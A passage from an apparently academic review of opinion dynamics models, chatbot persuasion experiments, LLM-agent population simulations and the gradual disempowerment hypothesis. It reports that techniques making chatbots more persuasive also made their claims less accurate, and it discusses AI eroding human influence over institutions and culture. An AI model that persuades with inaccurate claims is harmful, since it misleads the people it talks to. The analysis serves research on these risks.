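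*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users for six months around the 2024 US election. Together the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between users' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Two rankings had significant effects individually, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added news from credible and ideologically varied outlets.

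This effect is very small, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so a single result at the 5 percent level could be due to chance. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction and of similar size, which makes this one more credible. A platform could have a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so the rankings were not clearly bad for business, although users reported slightly worse experiences.

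Most opinion dynamics models have no variable for how people feel about each other. A population can become more hostile without changing its positions on policy, and vice versa, as on X in 2023, when positions changed but hostility did not increase. The reordering experiments show that ranking matters, but they do not test the models' predictions about how far apart opinions will be.

### Chatbots as persuaders

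A chatbot can respond to each person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rate their agreement again. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points towards its assigned side compared with a control group. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

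Giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Instructing it to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People evidently did not notice enough of the errors to offset the persuasive effect of hearing more claims.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had strong incentives to win. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

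| Persuader | Average shift towards assigned side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater. This suggests that the advantage came from supplying more information in the same conversation, since the AI's unrestricted replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' replies averaged 54.

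In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study with only about 50 participants, found that a shift in moral judgements was still present after two weeks.

Fading limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose a chatbot moves someone 10 points in a conversation each month, and 40 percent of any shift survives until the next conversation. If every conversation works equally well, the total shift just after each one approaches

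$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

People with fixed anchors would behave this way. But a single follow-up cannot distinguish people who are still returning to their old view from people who have settled on a new one, so these experiments don't show whether the anchors moved.

Attitudes also don't reliably predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but across persuasion strategies, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. A model that derives behaviour from a single opinion variable would not capture this.

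### Does influence fall with distance?

Under bounded confidence, a persuader has no direct influence on people whose opinions are too far away. Yet in the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who initially opposed the AI's side supported it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Some of them may have moved only from just below the midpoint to just above it. But the AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who initially agreed less (8.7 points) than among those who agreed more (3.7 points). DeGroot's rule predicts this pattern, because a persuader who closes a larger share of the gap has a bigger lead when the gap is wider. Part of the difference could be because people who already agree have less room to move.

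Evidence from social media looks more favourable to bounded confidence. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) studied homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, on Reddit and Twitter. They measured the range of opinions among the people each user replied to or followed, and compared it with the range in randomly rewired networks. The real ranges were narrower, moderately so for replies and more so for following. In the follower networks, more than 80 percent of users held an opinion within the range of the accounts they followed, compared with 57 to 60 percent in the Reddit reply networks.

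A range of contacts' opinions narrower than chance would produce does not establish a sharp confidence bound. Any user's contacts have a lowest and a highest opinion, and a gradual preference for similar people would also narrow the range. In some of the data, the number of contacts did not fall steadily as the difference in opinion grew, perhaps because some people reply in order to argue. Recommendation algorithms may also have selected some of the contacts.

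Bounded confidence combines a rule about whom people listen to with a rule about how they change their minds. Luan and colleagues tested only the first rule. They report that an earlier attempt to test the second on the Reddit data found limited support. The chatbot experiments did not test the first rule, because researchers paid people to have the conversation. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if people avoid views far from their own but can be persuaded by them once they engage. The experiment with Beijing students, who ignored foreign news until researchers encouraged them to read it, is consistent with this. If this is right, a confidence bound keeps a source from influencing people only while they control what they see.

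### Do people move away from views they dislike?

Some models assume repulsion, in which a disliked or very different opinion pushes people further away. Takács, Flache and Mäs tested this in controlled experiments and found that neither disagreement nor dislike had this effect (*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, 2016). On X, Democrats who saw more conservative content did not become noticeably more liberal either.

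Field evidence on feelings towards the other party is more mixed. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment by Levy in which subscribing to news from the other side slightly reduced polarization, while Piccardi and colleagues cite another in which exposure to the other side increased it. In Piccardi and colleagues' own experiment, extra hostile posts from the participants' own side made them colder towards their opponents. This is ordinary attraction, because participants were adopting their allies' hostility, though it can look like repulsion.

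Repulsion may still occur in particular settings, as the Ukrainian evidence on Russian television suggests. But it seems too unreliable to be a general rule for all agents, so a model that produces polarization only through repulsion relies on a weak assumption.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on people are expensive, so researchers increasingly simulate populations with language models that exchange arguments. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) gave 100 agents opposite opinions on whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. In each round, every agent received a neighbour's argument and could accept, reject or ignore it.

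When the agents ran on Meta's small Llama model, most of those in the two camps moved to mild or moderate agreement if there were enough links between the camps. When they ran on Google's Gemma, about half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed throughout, whatever the network. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions only when Cau and colleagues also told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. A researcher's conclusion about whether discussion brings people together could therefore have depended on which model they used.

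Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for the rule behind such simulations. They had networks of Llama, Qwen and Gemma agents discuss climate change, gun control and vaccines, and fitted an equation of this form:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_s\,s$$

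The four weights add up to 1, and $s$ is a position that depends only on the model and the topic. Including $s$ reduced the error in predicting average opinion by up to 88 percent. Anchoring and a preference for similar opinions added little.

The last term is mathematically the same as a stubborn source that every agent hears, with a long-run source weight of $\lambda_s/(\lambda_0+\lambda_s)$. In all nine combinations of model and topic, the fitted $\lambda_0$ is below 0.04 and $\lambda_s$ is between 0.17 and 0.37, which gives a source weight of 88 to 100 percent. Such a simulated population is therefore almost completely captured before anyone adds a broadcaster, and it has very little of the anchoring that experiments find in people. The term may partly reflect the prompts and the way opinions were scored. Probine and colleagues warn against using such populations in place of people without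 separate validation.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar pull in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026). Groups of 20 agents usually reached consensus, but DeGroot's rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral only 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side. However, the speed of agreement closely matched what the theory predicts from the network. These simulations may therefore help researchers study how quickly opinions spread through a network, but the opinion a group settles on mostly reflects the language model.

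## Can a population's opinions be summarised in a few variables?

Simulating each person, whether with simple rules or with language models, becomes impractical when opinion is only one part of a larger model. A model of a whole society also needs an economy and a state, and it usually describes each with a few quantities, such as output or tax revenue. Adding ten million simulated people would make it slow to run and hard to understand. Modellers would therefore like to describe opinion with a few numbers, such as the average view or the share of people who support a reform.

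A few variables can validly summarise a population's opinions only if their current values, together with the model's fixed settings and any outside influences, determine their next values. Mathematicians then call the equations for these variables closed. One way to test a summary is to compare two populations that differ in detail but have the same summary. If the summary changes differently in the two populations, it leaves out something that affects its later values.

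Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011), in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, study models in which randomly chosen pairs of people meet. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the current number of people who hold each opinion is enough to calculate the probabilities for the next step. If some pairs meet more often than others, it is generally not enough, and prediction can require a long record of past numbers.

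### When one number is enough

Consider a voter model in which anyone can copy anyone. A share $z$ of the population are zealots for one opinion, and the other opinion has no zealots. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary voters who hold the zealots' opinion, and let one unit of time be the time in which each person updates once on average. Then the expected share follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-p)\bigl[z + (1-z)\,p\bigr] - p\,(1-z)(1-p) = z\,(1-p)$$

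The first term counts ordinary voters who adopt the zealots' opinion, and the second counts those who abandon it. Copying among ordinary voters is equally likely to go either way, so it cancels out, leaving only direct copying from zealots. If zealots make up 1 percent of the population, the gap halves in about 69 units of time, as it did under DeGroot's rule when a source had 1 percent of everyone's attention.

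The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also reduces to one equation if everyone has the same anchoring $a$, gives the source the same share $b$ of their remaining attention, and influences each other person as much as that person influences them. Averaging the rule over the population gives

$$\bar{x}(t+1) = a\,\bar{x}(0) + (1-a)\bigl[(1-b)\,\bar{x}(t) + b\,s\bigr]$$

In the earlier example, a source at 80 moved the average opinion of a public with anchoring of 0.05 from 20 to about 59. For that public, this equation gives an average of 25.7 after the first step, without any other information about individuals.

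This equation can fail when some people have more influence than others. Suppose one of the three people in a line starts at 60 and the others at 0, with no source or anchoring, so the average is 20. After one step, the average rises to 26.7 if the person at 60 is in the middle, but falls to 16.7 if that person is at an end. An average weighted by social power stays constant in both cases. When $a$ and $b$ are equal for everyone, the equation holds for this weighted average, but an ordinary opinion survey does not measure social power.

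A closed equation can also describe people wrongly. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) studies voters who adopt an opinion at a rate proportional to $p^q$, where $p$ is the share of people who hold it. The ordinary voter model has $q = 1$. At $q = 0.5$, an opinion held by 1 percent of people attracts voters at the rate that one held by 10 percent would in the ordinary model. In a very large population, $p$ still determines its own next value, but the outcome depends on $q$. If 10 percent of people are zealots who never give up one opinion, the equation implies that everyone ends up with that opinion at $q = 1$. At $q = 0.5$, about 45 percent of ordinary voters end up with the other opinion. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments on people have found values of $q$ below 1.

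### When the average is not enough

In a bounded confidence model, the average opinion is not enough to predict how a population will respond to a source. Suppose everyone in one population has an opinion of 0.5, while in another half are at 0 and half are at 1. Both populations average 0.5. A source then broadcasts 0.9 to people with a confidence bound of 0.2. Nobody in the first population is close enough to respond. In the second, the people at 1 move to 0.9 and the people at 0 don't move, so the source lowers the average to 0.45, further from its own position.

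Adding the spread of opinions as a second variable does not solve the problem. Suppose one population has half its people at 0.4 and half at 0.6. Another has 84 percent at 0.5, 8 percent at 0.25 and 8 percent at 0.75. Both have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The same source has no effect on the first population, but in the second it moves the 8 percent at 0.75 up to 0.9, which raises the average to 0.512.

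The number of people within the source's range would be a better variable, but its current value does not determine its next value either, because that also depends on how many people are just outside the range and whether conversation will bring them in.

### Following the whole distribution

One approach is to count how many people hold each opinion, without recording who they are, and use an equation to describe how this distribution changes. In a large population where everyone can influence everyone, people with the same opinion and the same sources are interchangeable, so the distribution is enough to calculate how opinions will change.

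Averaging a single broadcaster into the population would make no sense, because it is not interchangeable with anyone else. Helfmann and colleagues therefore use a partial mean-field model, which keeps each medium and influencer as a separate agent and describes only ordinary people by opinion distributions. Each combination of medium and influencer that a person can follow has its own distribution, so two media and four influencers require eight. Random influences spread each distribution out, other people and the sources pull it towards their own opinions, and people who change influencer move from one distribution to another.

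Averaged over 1,000 runs, this model closely matched the full simulation with only 250 people. The full simulation compares every pair of people, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the computation. The reduced model's computation depends instead on how finely it divides the range of opinions. This made it practical for Helfmann and colleagues to search for the best responses to a rival influencer. In one search, a medium cut the newcomer's average audience from 10 percent of people to about 6 percent by moving away from the corner the newcomer was heading for.

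The reduced model still has many variables. If it divides each issue into 20 intervals, eight distributions over two issues require 3,200 numbers, and a single distribution over ten issues requires about 10 trillion. The method is therefore practical for modelling a large population's opinions on a few issues, but not for modelling a whole culture in detail.

It also assumes that every ordinary person can influence every other. *Feedback Loops in Opinion Dynamics of Agent-Based Models with Multiplicative Noise* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Köppl and Djurdjevac, 2022) partly relaxes this assumption by giving each person a position in an abstract social space as well as an opinion. People influence only those near them, and they move towards neighbours on their own side of an issue and away from those on the other side. The reduced model follows the joint distribution of positions and opinions, which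 preserves some information about who influences whom but adds dimensions to the calculation.

### Groups, neighbours and past values

Another solution is to keep a separate summary for each community. Banisch and colleagues show that the number of people with each opinion in each group is a valid summary if contact is uniform within groups, even if it differs between them. A country with five such groups and two opinions would need only five variables.

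If the groups are unknown, past values of the opinion shares can partly replace them. *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading* (Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte, 2020) simulated 5,000 people choosing among three opinions. When everyone could influence everyone, the current share of each opinion predicted the next shares well, and earlier values did not help. When people formed two communities with few links between them, predictions from current shares were poor, but adding one earlier value improved them greatly.

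Overall support of 50 percent could mean 50 percent in each of two communities, or 90 percent in one and 10 percent in the other. These cases have different futures, and usually different pasts, so an earlier value of overall support helps to tell them apart. The simplest rule fitted to the two communities predicts that each share will keep changing in the same direction, at about 97 percent of its previous speed. With five communities, the predictions kept improving slightly until they used almost 20 past values. Such a rule may stop working if a new source or a redesigned feed changes how people influence one another, because its coefficients were fitted to data from before the change.

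Local networks can make opinions hard to summarise even without separate communities. In *Neighborhood approximations for non-linear voter models*, Schweitzer and Behera (2016) modelled people in a ring, each responding to their own opinion and those of their two neighbours, with either the majority or the minority view having extra influence. An equation for the overall share of people holding an opinion failed because it left out the correlation between neighbours' opinions. Including the correlation between pairs of neighbours worked in some cases, and tracking how often each pattern of three adjacent opinions occurred worked very well.

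Three people who each hold one of two opinions can form eight patterns of opinion, and a person and their ten contacts can form 2,048 if each contact is counted separately. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) avoids approximation by merging only patterns that the network's symmetries make equivalent. This greatly reduces the number of variables in a regular network, but real social networks are unlikely to have many exact symmetries.

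### Using simulations in place of a formula

Sometimes a few variables seem to determine their own future, but nobody can derive the equation for how they change. Numerical coarse-graining uses short simulations in place of that equation. *Noise Reduction in Coarse Bifurcation Analysis of Stochastic Agent-Based Models* (Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey, 2014) applies this method to a model of consumers who choose between two products based on their own preferences and other people's purchases. If consumers conform enough, nearly everyone settles on the same product, including the half who think it is worse.

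The method has three steps:

1. Create a detailed population that matches the current summary, such as 60 percent buying the first product.
2. Simulate the individual consumers for a short time.
3. Calculate the summary again.

Repeating this from different starting points reveals resting points, where the summary would stay constant. It can also find unstable resting points, which an ordinary simulation moves away from, and the settings at which a resting point loses its stability. In one case, two factions with opposite preferences buy different products. As the division between their preferences becomes less sharp, this arrangement breaks down and one product takes over, except in pockets of resistance.

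The modeller still has to write and run the full simulation. Random variation is also a problem, because the method compares results from slightly different starting points and the variation can be larger than the difference between them. Avitabile and colleagues' main contribution is a way to remove this noise from the comparison.

The first step can also go wrong. A modeller who knows only that the average opinion is 0.5 could create the population with everyone at 0.5 or the one split between 0 and 1, and the source at 0.9 would affect the two populations differently. The method works only if the details the summary omits quickly settle into a pattern that the summary determines.

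### Coupling opinions to an epidemic

Researchers have reduced a population's opinions to one variable and connected it to an epidemic model. *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which people are susceptible, infectious or no longer able to transmit a disease. Each person also has an opinion between −1 (complete rejection of protective measures) and 1 (complete support). Supporters are less likely to catch or spread the disease, and a rise in infections makes people more supportive.

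At first the equations do not close. The number of new infections depends on the average opinion among susceptible people. Infection removes the least cautious of them fastest, so the change in that average depends on how widely their opinions vary. The equation for that variation requires still more detail about the distribution, and each further equation requires another.

Bondesan and colleagues stop the sequence by assuming that people exchange opinions much faster than the disease spreads. Opinions in each health group then settle into a known distribution around the same average, $m$. If $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, the whole model reduces to

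$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta(1-m)^2 S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta(1-m)^2 S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -k\,\bigl[m-\mu(I)\bigr]$$

Here $\beta$ is how easily the disease spreads, $\gamma$ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, and $k$ is the speed at which average opinion $m$ approaches $\mu(I)$, the level of caution that the current number of infections encourages. Raising $m$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts transmission to a quarter. The epidemic affects opinion only through $I$, and opinion affects the epidemic only through $m$. A cultural variable could be coupled to a model of an economy or a state in the same way.

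Bondesan and colleagues fitted the model to Italy's first wave of COVID-19. They estimated the disease's basic behaviour from the two weeks before the national lockdown, then inferred how cautious the population had to be for the model to match later cases. Their fitted curve for $\mu$ follows the inferred values closely and becomes neutral when about 0.16 percent of the population is infectious.

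This is weak evidence that $m$ measures opinion, because those values came from case numbers. The lockdown also reduced contact between people regardless of their opinions, and testing changed over the same period. Bondesan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. When they added the average sentiment of Italian Twitter posts as a direct measure of opinion, the sentiment measure received only about 17 percent of the weight on average.

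The assumption that opinions change faster than the rest of a model may be reasonable for attitudes to masks during an epidemic that lasts for months. It is harder to justify for values that change as slowly as the institutions in the model.

### Rare events and past exposure

Even an exact equation for the expected share of people holding an opinion may not describe what happens in any single population. In a voter model with 100 people, no zealots and one initial dissenter, the expected share of dissenters stays at 1 percent. In individual runs, the dissenting view eventually disappears 99 percent of the time and takes over the whole population 1 percent of the time. If a government adopts the dissenters' policy once a majority supports it, a model that passes only the expected share to the government will never show the policy being adopted, even though it would be adopted in every population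 where the dissenting view takes over.

A large population does not always remove such chance effects. Mobilia and colleagues found that when two opposed camps have $Z$ zealots each, the typical size of the swings in opinion is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Z}$, however many ordinary voters there are. If each camp has 50 zealots and anyone can copy anyone, the share holding either opinion typically strays about 5 percentage points from one half, whether there are ten thousand ordinary voters or ten million. A larger population takes longer to drift that far. A modeller can add random variation to the equation for the average, but then has to run the resulting model many times to see the range of outcomes.

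A summary of current opinion can also omit past exposure. Suppose two publics both average 40 today, all outside sources have stopped, and people's anchoring to their original views is 0.05. At the next step, the average falls to 39 in the public whose original views averaged 20 and rises to 41 in the one whose original views averaged 60. The equation for the average must therefore include the average anchor, which a survey of current opinions does not measure. If anchors move, a second equation must describe how they change.

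## Can these models supply the cultural part of a model of gradual disempowerment?

A few variables can sometimes represent a whole population, so modellers could in principle connect an opinion model to models of an economy and a state. Whether it would make a good cultural component depends on the role of culture in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

### The cultural argument

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat these as variants that compete to spread, and until now every variant has needed people to carry it. Useful practices, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Very harmful practices tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined.

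AI could weaken this protection because it can create, spread and select culture without people. Variants that are easy for AI systems to understand and pass on would have an advantage. Culture could also change too fast for people to develop "antibodies", such as their learned wariness of spam. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and a few lines of prompting later drew similar behaviour from other companies' models. *Memetic Capture* presents this as a pattern that spread through AI training rather than through people. But people chose to share the conversations, so the example is better evidence that AI can preserve a cultural pattern than that culture no longer needs people to spread it.

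Culture also connects to the economy and the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend money to change public opinion and policy, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to use one system to protect another can backfire. A state that regulates culture to protect people gains power over how they understand the world. Giving voters more power over the state makes it more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in words, and they list where any tipping points lie as an open question.

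### What the component would take in and give out

The cultural part would have to take conditions in the economy and the state as inputs and produce attitudes that affect both. The table lists the main quantities and where they would enter the opinion models.

| Quantity | Direction | Place in an opinion model |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the culture people consume | In, from the economy | Attention $b$ that people give to AI sources |
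| AI's share of decisions about what people see | In, from the economy | The weights $w_{ij}$ |
| Concentration of sources | In, from the economy | Number of sources, their positions and their shares of attention |
| Regulation | In, from the state | Limits on any of the above |
| Support for institutions that keep people influential | Out, to the state and the economy | Average opinion, or the share of supporters |

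*Memetic Capture* proposes a way to measure some of the inputs. Its index is a weighted average of the human share of cultural production, the human share of selection, how much people take part in culture with other people, and the diversity of AI-made and AI-selected culture. This average can hide large changes in its components. With equal weights, for example, it would stay the same if the human share of selection fell from 60 to 20 percent while diversity rose from 40 to 80 percent. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring a review when any one measure drops sharply. A model would do better to use the four measures as separate inputs.

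The opinion model's output could be public support for competitive elections, independent courts or rules that require human approval of important decisions. Support alone does not protect these institutions, because a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and no longer needs human soldiers or officials can more easily ignore what the public wants. The political model must therefore determine how much effect public support has.

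### Culture and political power

Economists have already built models that connect culture to institutions. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, divide society into elites and civil society, and allow two cultural traits within one of these groups. Let $q$ be the share of that group with the first trait, and $\beta$ the group's political power, measured by the weight its interests get in government policy. Then

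$$\beta_{t+1}-\beta_t = h\,P(\beta_t, q_{t+1}), \qquad q_{t+1}-q_t = q_t(1-q_t)\,S(\beta_{t+1}, q_{t+1})$$

Here $P$ is the gap between the policy a government would choose if it could bind itself in advance and the policy it chooses when it can't. Power shifts in the direction that narrows this gap, at a speed set by the positive factor $h$. The term $S$ is the first trait's advantage in spreading, which can arise, for example, because parents who have the trait try harder to pass it on.

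In one example, the elite consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live off taxes on workers, and bourgeois, who share the workers' preferences. When the bourgeois dominate, they may give workers some control over taxes, because workers who expect lower taxes work harder. Aristocrats then have less reason to pass on their taste for leisure, so the bourgeois share of the elite grows and the elite gives up more power. Culture and institutions are complements in this case, since each reinforces changes in the other. If the bourgeois start with too little influence, the process never begins and the old institutions survive.

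Culture and institutions can also be substitutes. In Bisin and Verdier's second example, political representation encourages civic-mindedness. But as citizens become more civic-minded, there is less need to give them formal power as a safeguard against corrupt officials, so a democratic reform leads to its own partial reversal.

Suppose that each extra point of political power eventually raises the trait's share by 0.8 points, and each extra point of that share raises political power by 0.5 points. A reform that directly adds one point of power then adds

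$$\frac{1}{1-0.8\times 0.5} \approx 1.67 \text{ points}$$

in the long run. If the second effect is −0.5 instead, the reform adds only 0.71 points. If both effects are positive and their product is above 1, the balance is unstable and a small change can grow until society reaches an extreme. Bisin and Verdier find that such systems can have several resting points and show hysteresis.

In these terms, gradual disempowerment requires culture and institutions to be strong complements, so that each loss of influence leads to another. Researchers could measure this complementarity. The model has no dominant source, though. Bisin and Verdier discuss adding "cultural leaders", such as states and churches, that deliberately influence which traits spread, but they consider a full version too complex to solve.

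Feedback between centres of power need not produce more than one outcome. Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, model state power $L$ and society's power $R$ as competitors:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = L\,(1-L-a_{12}R), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \rho R\,(1-R-a_{21}L)$$

The coefficients $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ measure how much each side holds back the other, and $\rho$ is society's relative speed of adjustment. If both coefficients are below 1 and both sides start with some power, they always reach the same balance, but they return to it more slowly as the coefficients approach 1. With $\rho = 1$, an imbalance halves in about 2 units of time if both coefficients are 0.5, and in about 13 if both are 0.9. An observer could easily mistake this slower recovery for a permanent loss of power. The equations can have two alternative end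 states when both coefficients exceed 1, a case that Kavadar and colleagues deliberately exclude.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2024), in *Culture, Institutions and Social Equilibria*, object to equations in which culture changes gradually, like Bisin and Verdier's. They see culture as a repertoire of attributes that people can connect in different ways. The attributes can last for centuries, but their connections and political meaning can change within a few years. For example, supporters and opponents of the Stuart kings in seventeenth-century England appealed to the Bible and to old English traditions. Supporters read them as giving kings a divine right to rule, but a rival interpretation based on popular sovereignty spread quickly during the political upheavals of the time.

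Opinion models can represent rapid change, since the Ising-type and threshold models already produce sudden jumps. But those jumps are between positions that the modeller defined in advance. A model that tracks support for the king could show that support collapsing, but not people combining old ideas into a new theory of government.

### Knowledge that can collapse

People might also lose influence without changing their values, because they no longer know enough to judge what institutions are doing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people study their own cases, they also produce a little general knowledge that others can use later. Accurate AI advice about their own cases gives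 them less reason to study, so they add less to general knowledge.

Let $X$ be the precision of a community's general knowledge, $e$ the average effort people put into learning, $N$ the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda$ the general knowledge that each unit of effort produces. Then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda N e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

The term $\Sigma^2$ represents changes in the world that make old knowledge less useful. Effort rises with $X$, because facts about a case are of little use to someone who can't interpret them. Effort falls as AI advice becomes more accurate.

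Collapse can become a trap if people cut their effort sharply when the return to learning falls. The critical value of the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is 4, at which a 1 percent fall in the return reduces effort by about 4 percent. This threshold comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain a small stock of knowledge, $X$. Halving the stock cuts the maintenance effort to a quarter, while the effort people make is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon = 2$, halving the stock halves their effort, which is more than enough to start rebuilding. If $\varepsilon = 6$, their effort falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

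When the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is not too accurate, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it. More accurate advice raises the amount it needs to start with, and beyond a critical accuracy every community loses its general knowledge. Withdrawing the AI would not bring that knowledge back (hysteresis), because a stock near zero would keep shrinking even without AI. When the elasticity is below 4, better advice still reduces general knowledge, but a stock near zero no longer keeps shrinking. Pooling knowledge among more people makes a community more resilient in both cases.

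An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10 percent fall in the return to learning would have to reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI for answers. This supports the first step of their mechanism, but it doesn't show that people respond strongly enough to cause a collapse.

The main version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge, although *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) includes scientific results among the new cultural traits that AI generates. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, some remains even in the collapsed state. This knowledge would help people oversee institutions only if they could understand it.

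*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a similar trap in terms of human capability and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Below a certain level of AI capability, a population's starting point determines whether it keeps its skills or becomes dependent on AI.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, claims to simulate feedback across economic, political and cultural systems. The formal model links only human decision-making capacity $C$ and the share of decisions $D$ that institutions delegate to AI:

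$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t - \alpha u_t), \qquad D_t = f(S_t,\,1/C_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise, and $S_t$ measures how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing issues. The function $f$ is unspecified and no variable represents culture, so the links between economy, politics and culture are described only in words. No term in the equation for $C$ can increase $C$. With Sahoo's value of 8 percent for $\delta$ and half of all decisions delegated, capacity halves in 17 years even if people use it constantly. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model, so the equations are not evidence that it will happen.

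### A threshold with and without hysteresis

None of these models directly connects a dominant source to support for institutions. The following equation is an invented illustration of such a link, with numbers that do not come from data. Let $c$ be the share of people who support rules that keep people influential. People who have stopped supporting the rules return at rate $a$. A source that profits from weaker rules erodes support, and its strength $k(1-c)$ grows as support falls, because weaker rules leave it richer and freer to campaign. Then

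$$\frac{dc}{dt} = a(1-c) - k(1-c)\,c = (1-c)(a-kc)$$

Full support is stable only if $k$ is below $a$. If $k$ is larger, a few doubters are enough to start a decline that ends at $c = a/k$. With $a = 0.1$ and $k = 0.4$, support falls to 0.25.

This is a threshold without hysteresis. When $k$ is slightly above $a$, support settles slightly below 1, and if a regulator brings $k$ back below $a$, full support returns. The recovery can be slow. At $k = 0.4$, support falls from 0.99 to 0.26 in about 29 units of time. If $k$ then drops to 0.04, support takes about 65 units to return to 0.99.

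Now suppose that people return only after hearing from two supporters, as in complex contagion. The chance that two randomly chosen people both support the rules is $c^2$, so the rate of return becomes $ac^2$:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,(1-c)(ac-k)$$

The source is the same as before, but a temporary increase in its strength can now have a permanent effect.

| Stage, with $a = 0.1$ | People return on their own | People return only through other supporters |
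|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.04$, support starts near 1 | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |
| $k$ increases to 0.4 | Falls to 0.25 | Falls towards 0 |
| $k$ goes back to 0.04 | Returns to 1 | Recovers only if support is still above 0.4 |

Whether the damage is reversible therefore depends on the form of the feedback. People might return on their own because a bad automated decision harmed them. But if they return through conversation with other supporters, AI companions that replace those conversations would make recovery harder.

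Both versions leave out organised resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect conflict, political mobilisation and changes in how people interpret AI. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and cultural antibodies and explain why both might fail. But the objection does identify a missing term. Suppose that, in the first version, people mobilise as support falls, which adds $m(1-c)$ to the rate of return. Support then settles at

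$$\frac{a+m}{k+m}$$

With $m = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$ and $k = 0.4$, this is 0.5 instead of 0.25. Mobilisation limits the decline but does not prevent it, because full support still becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds $a$.

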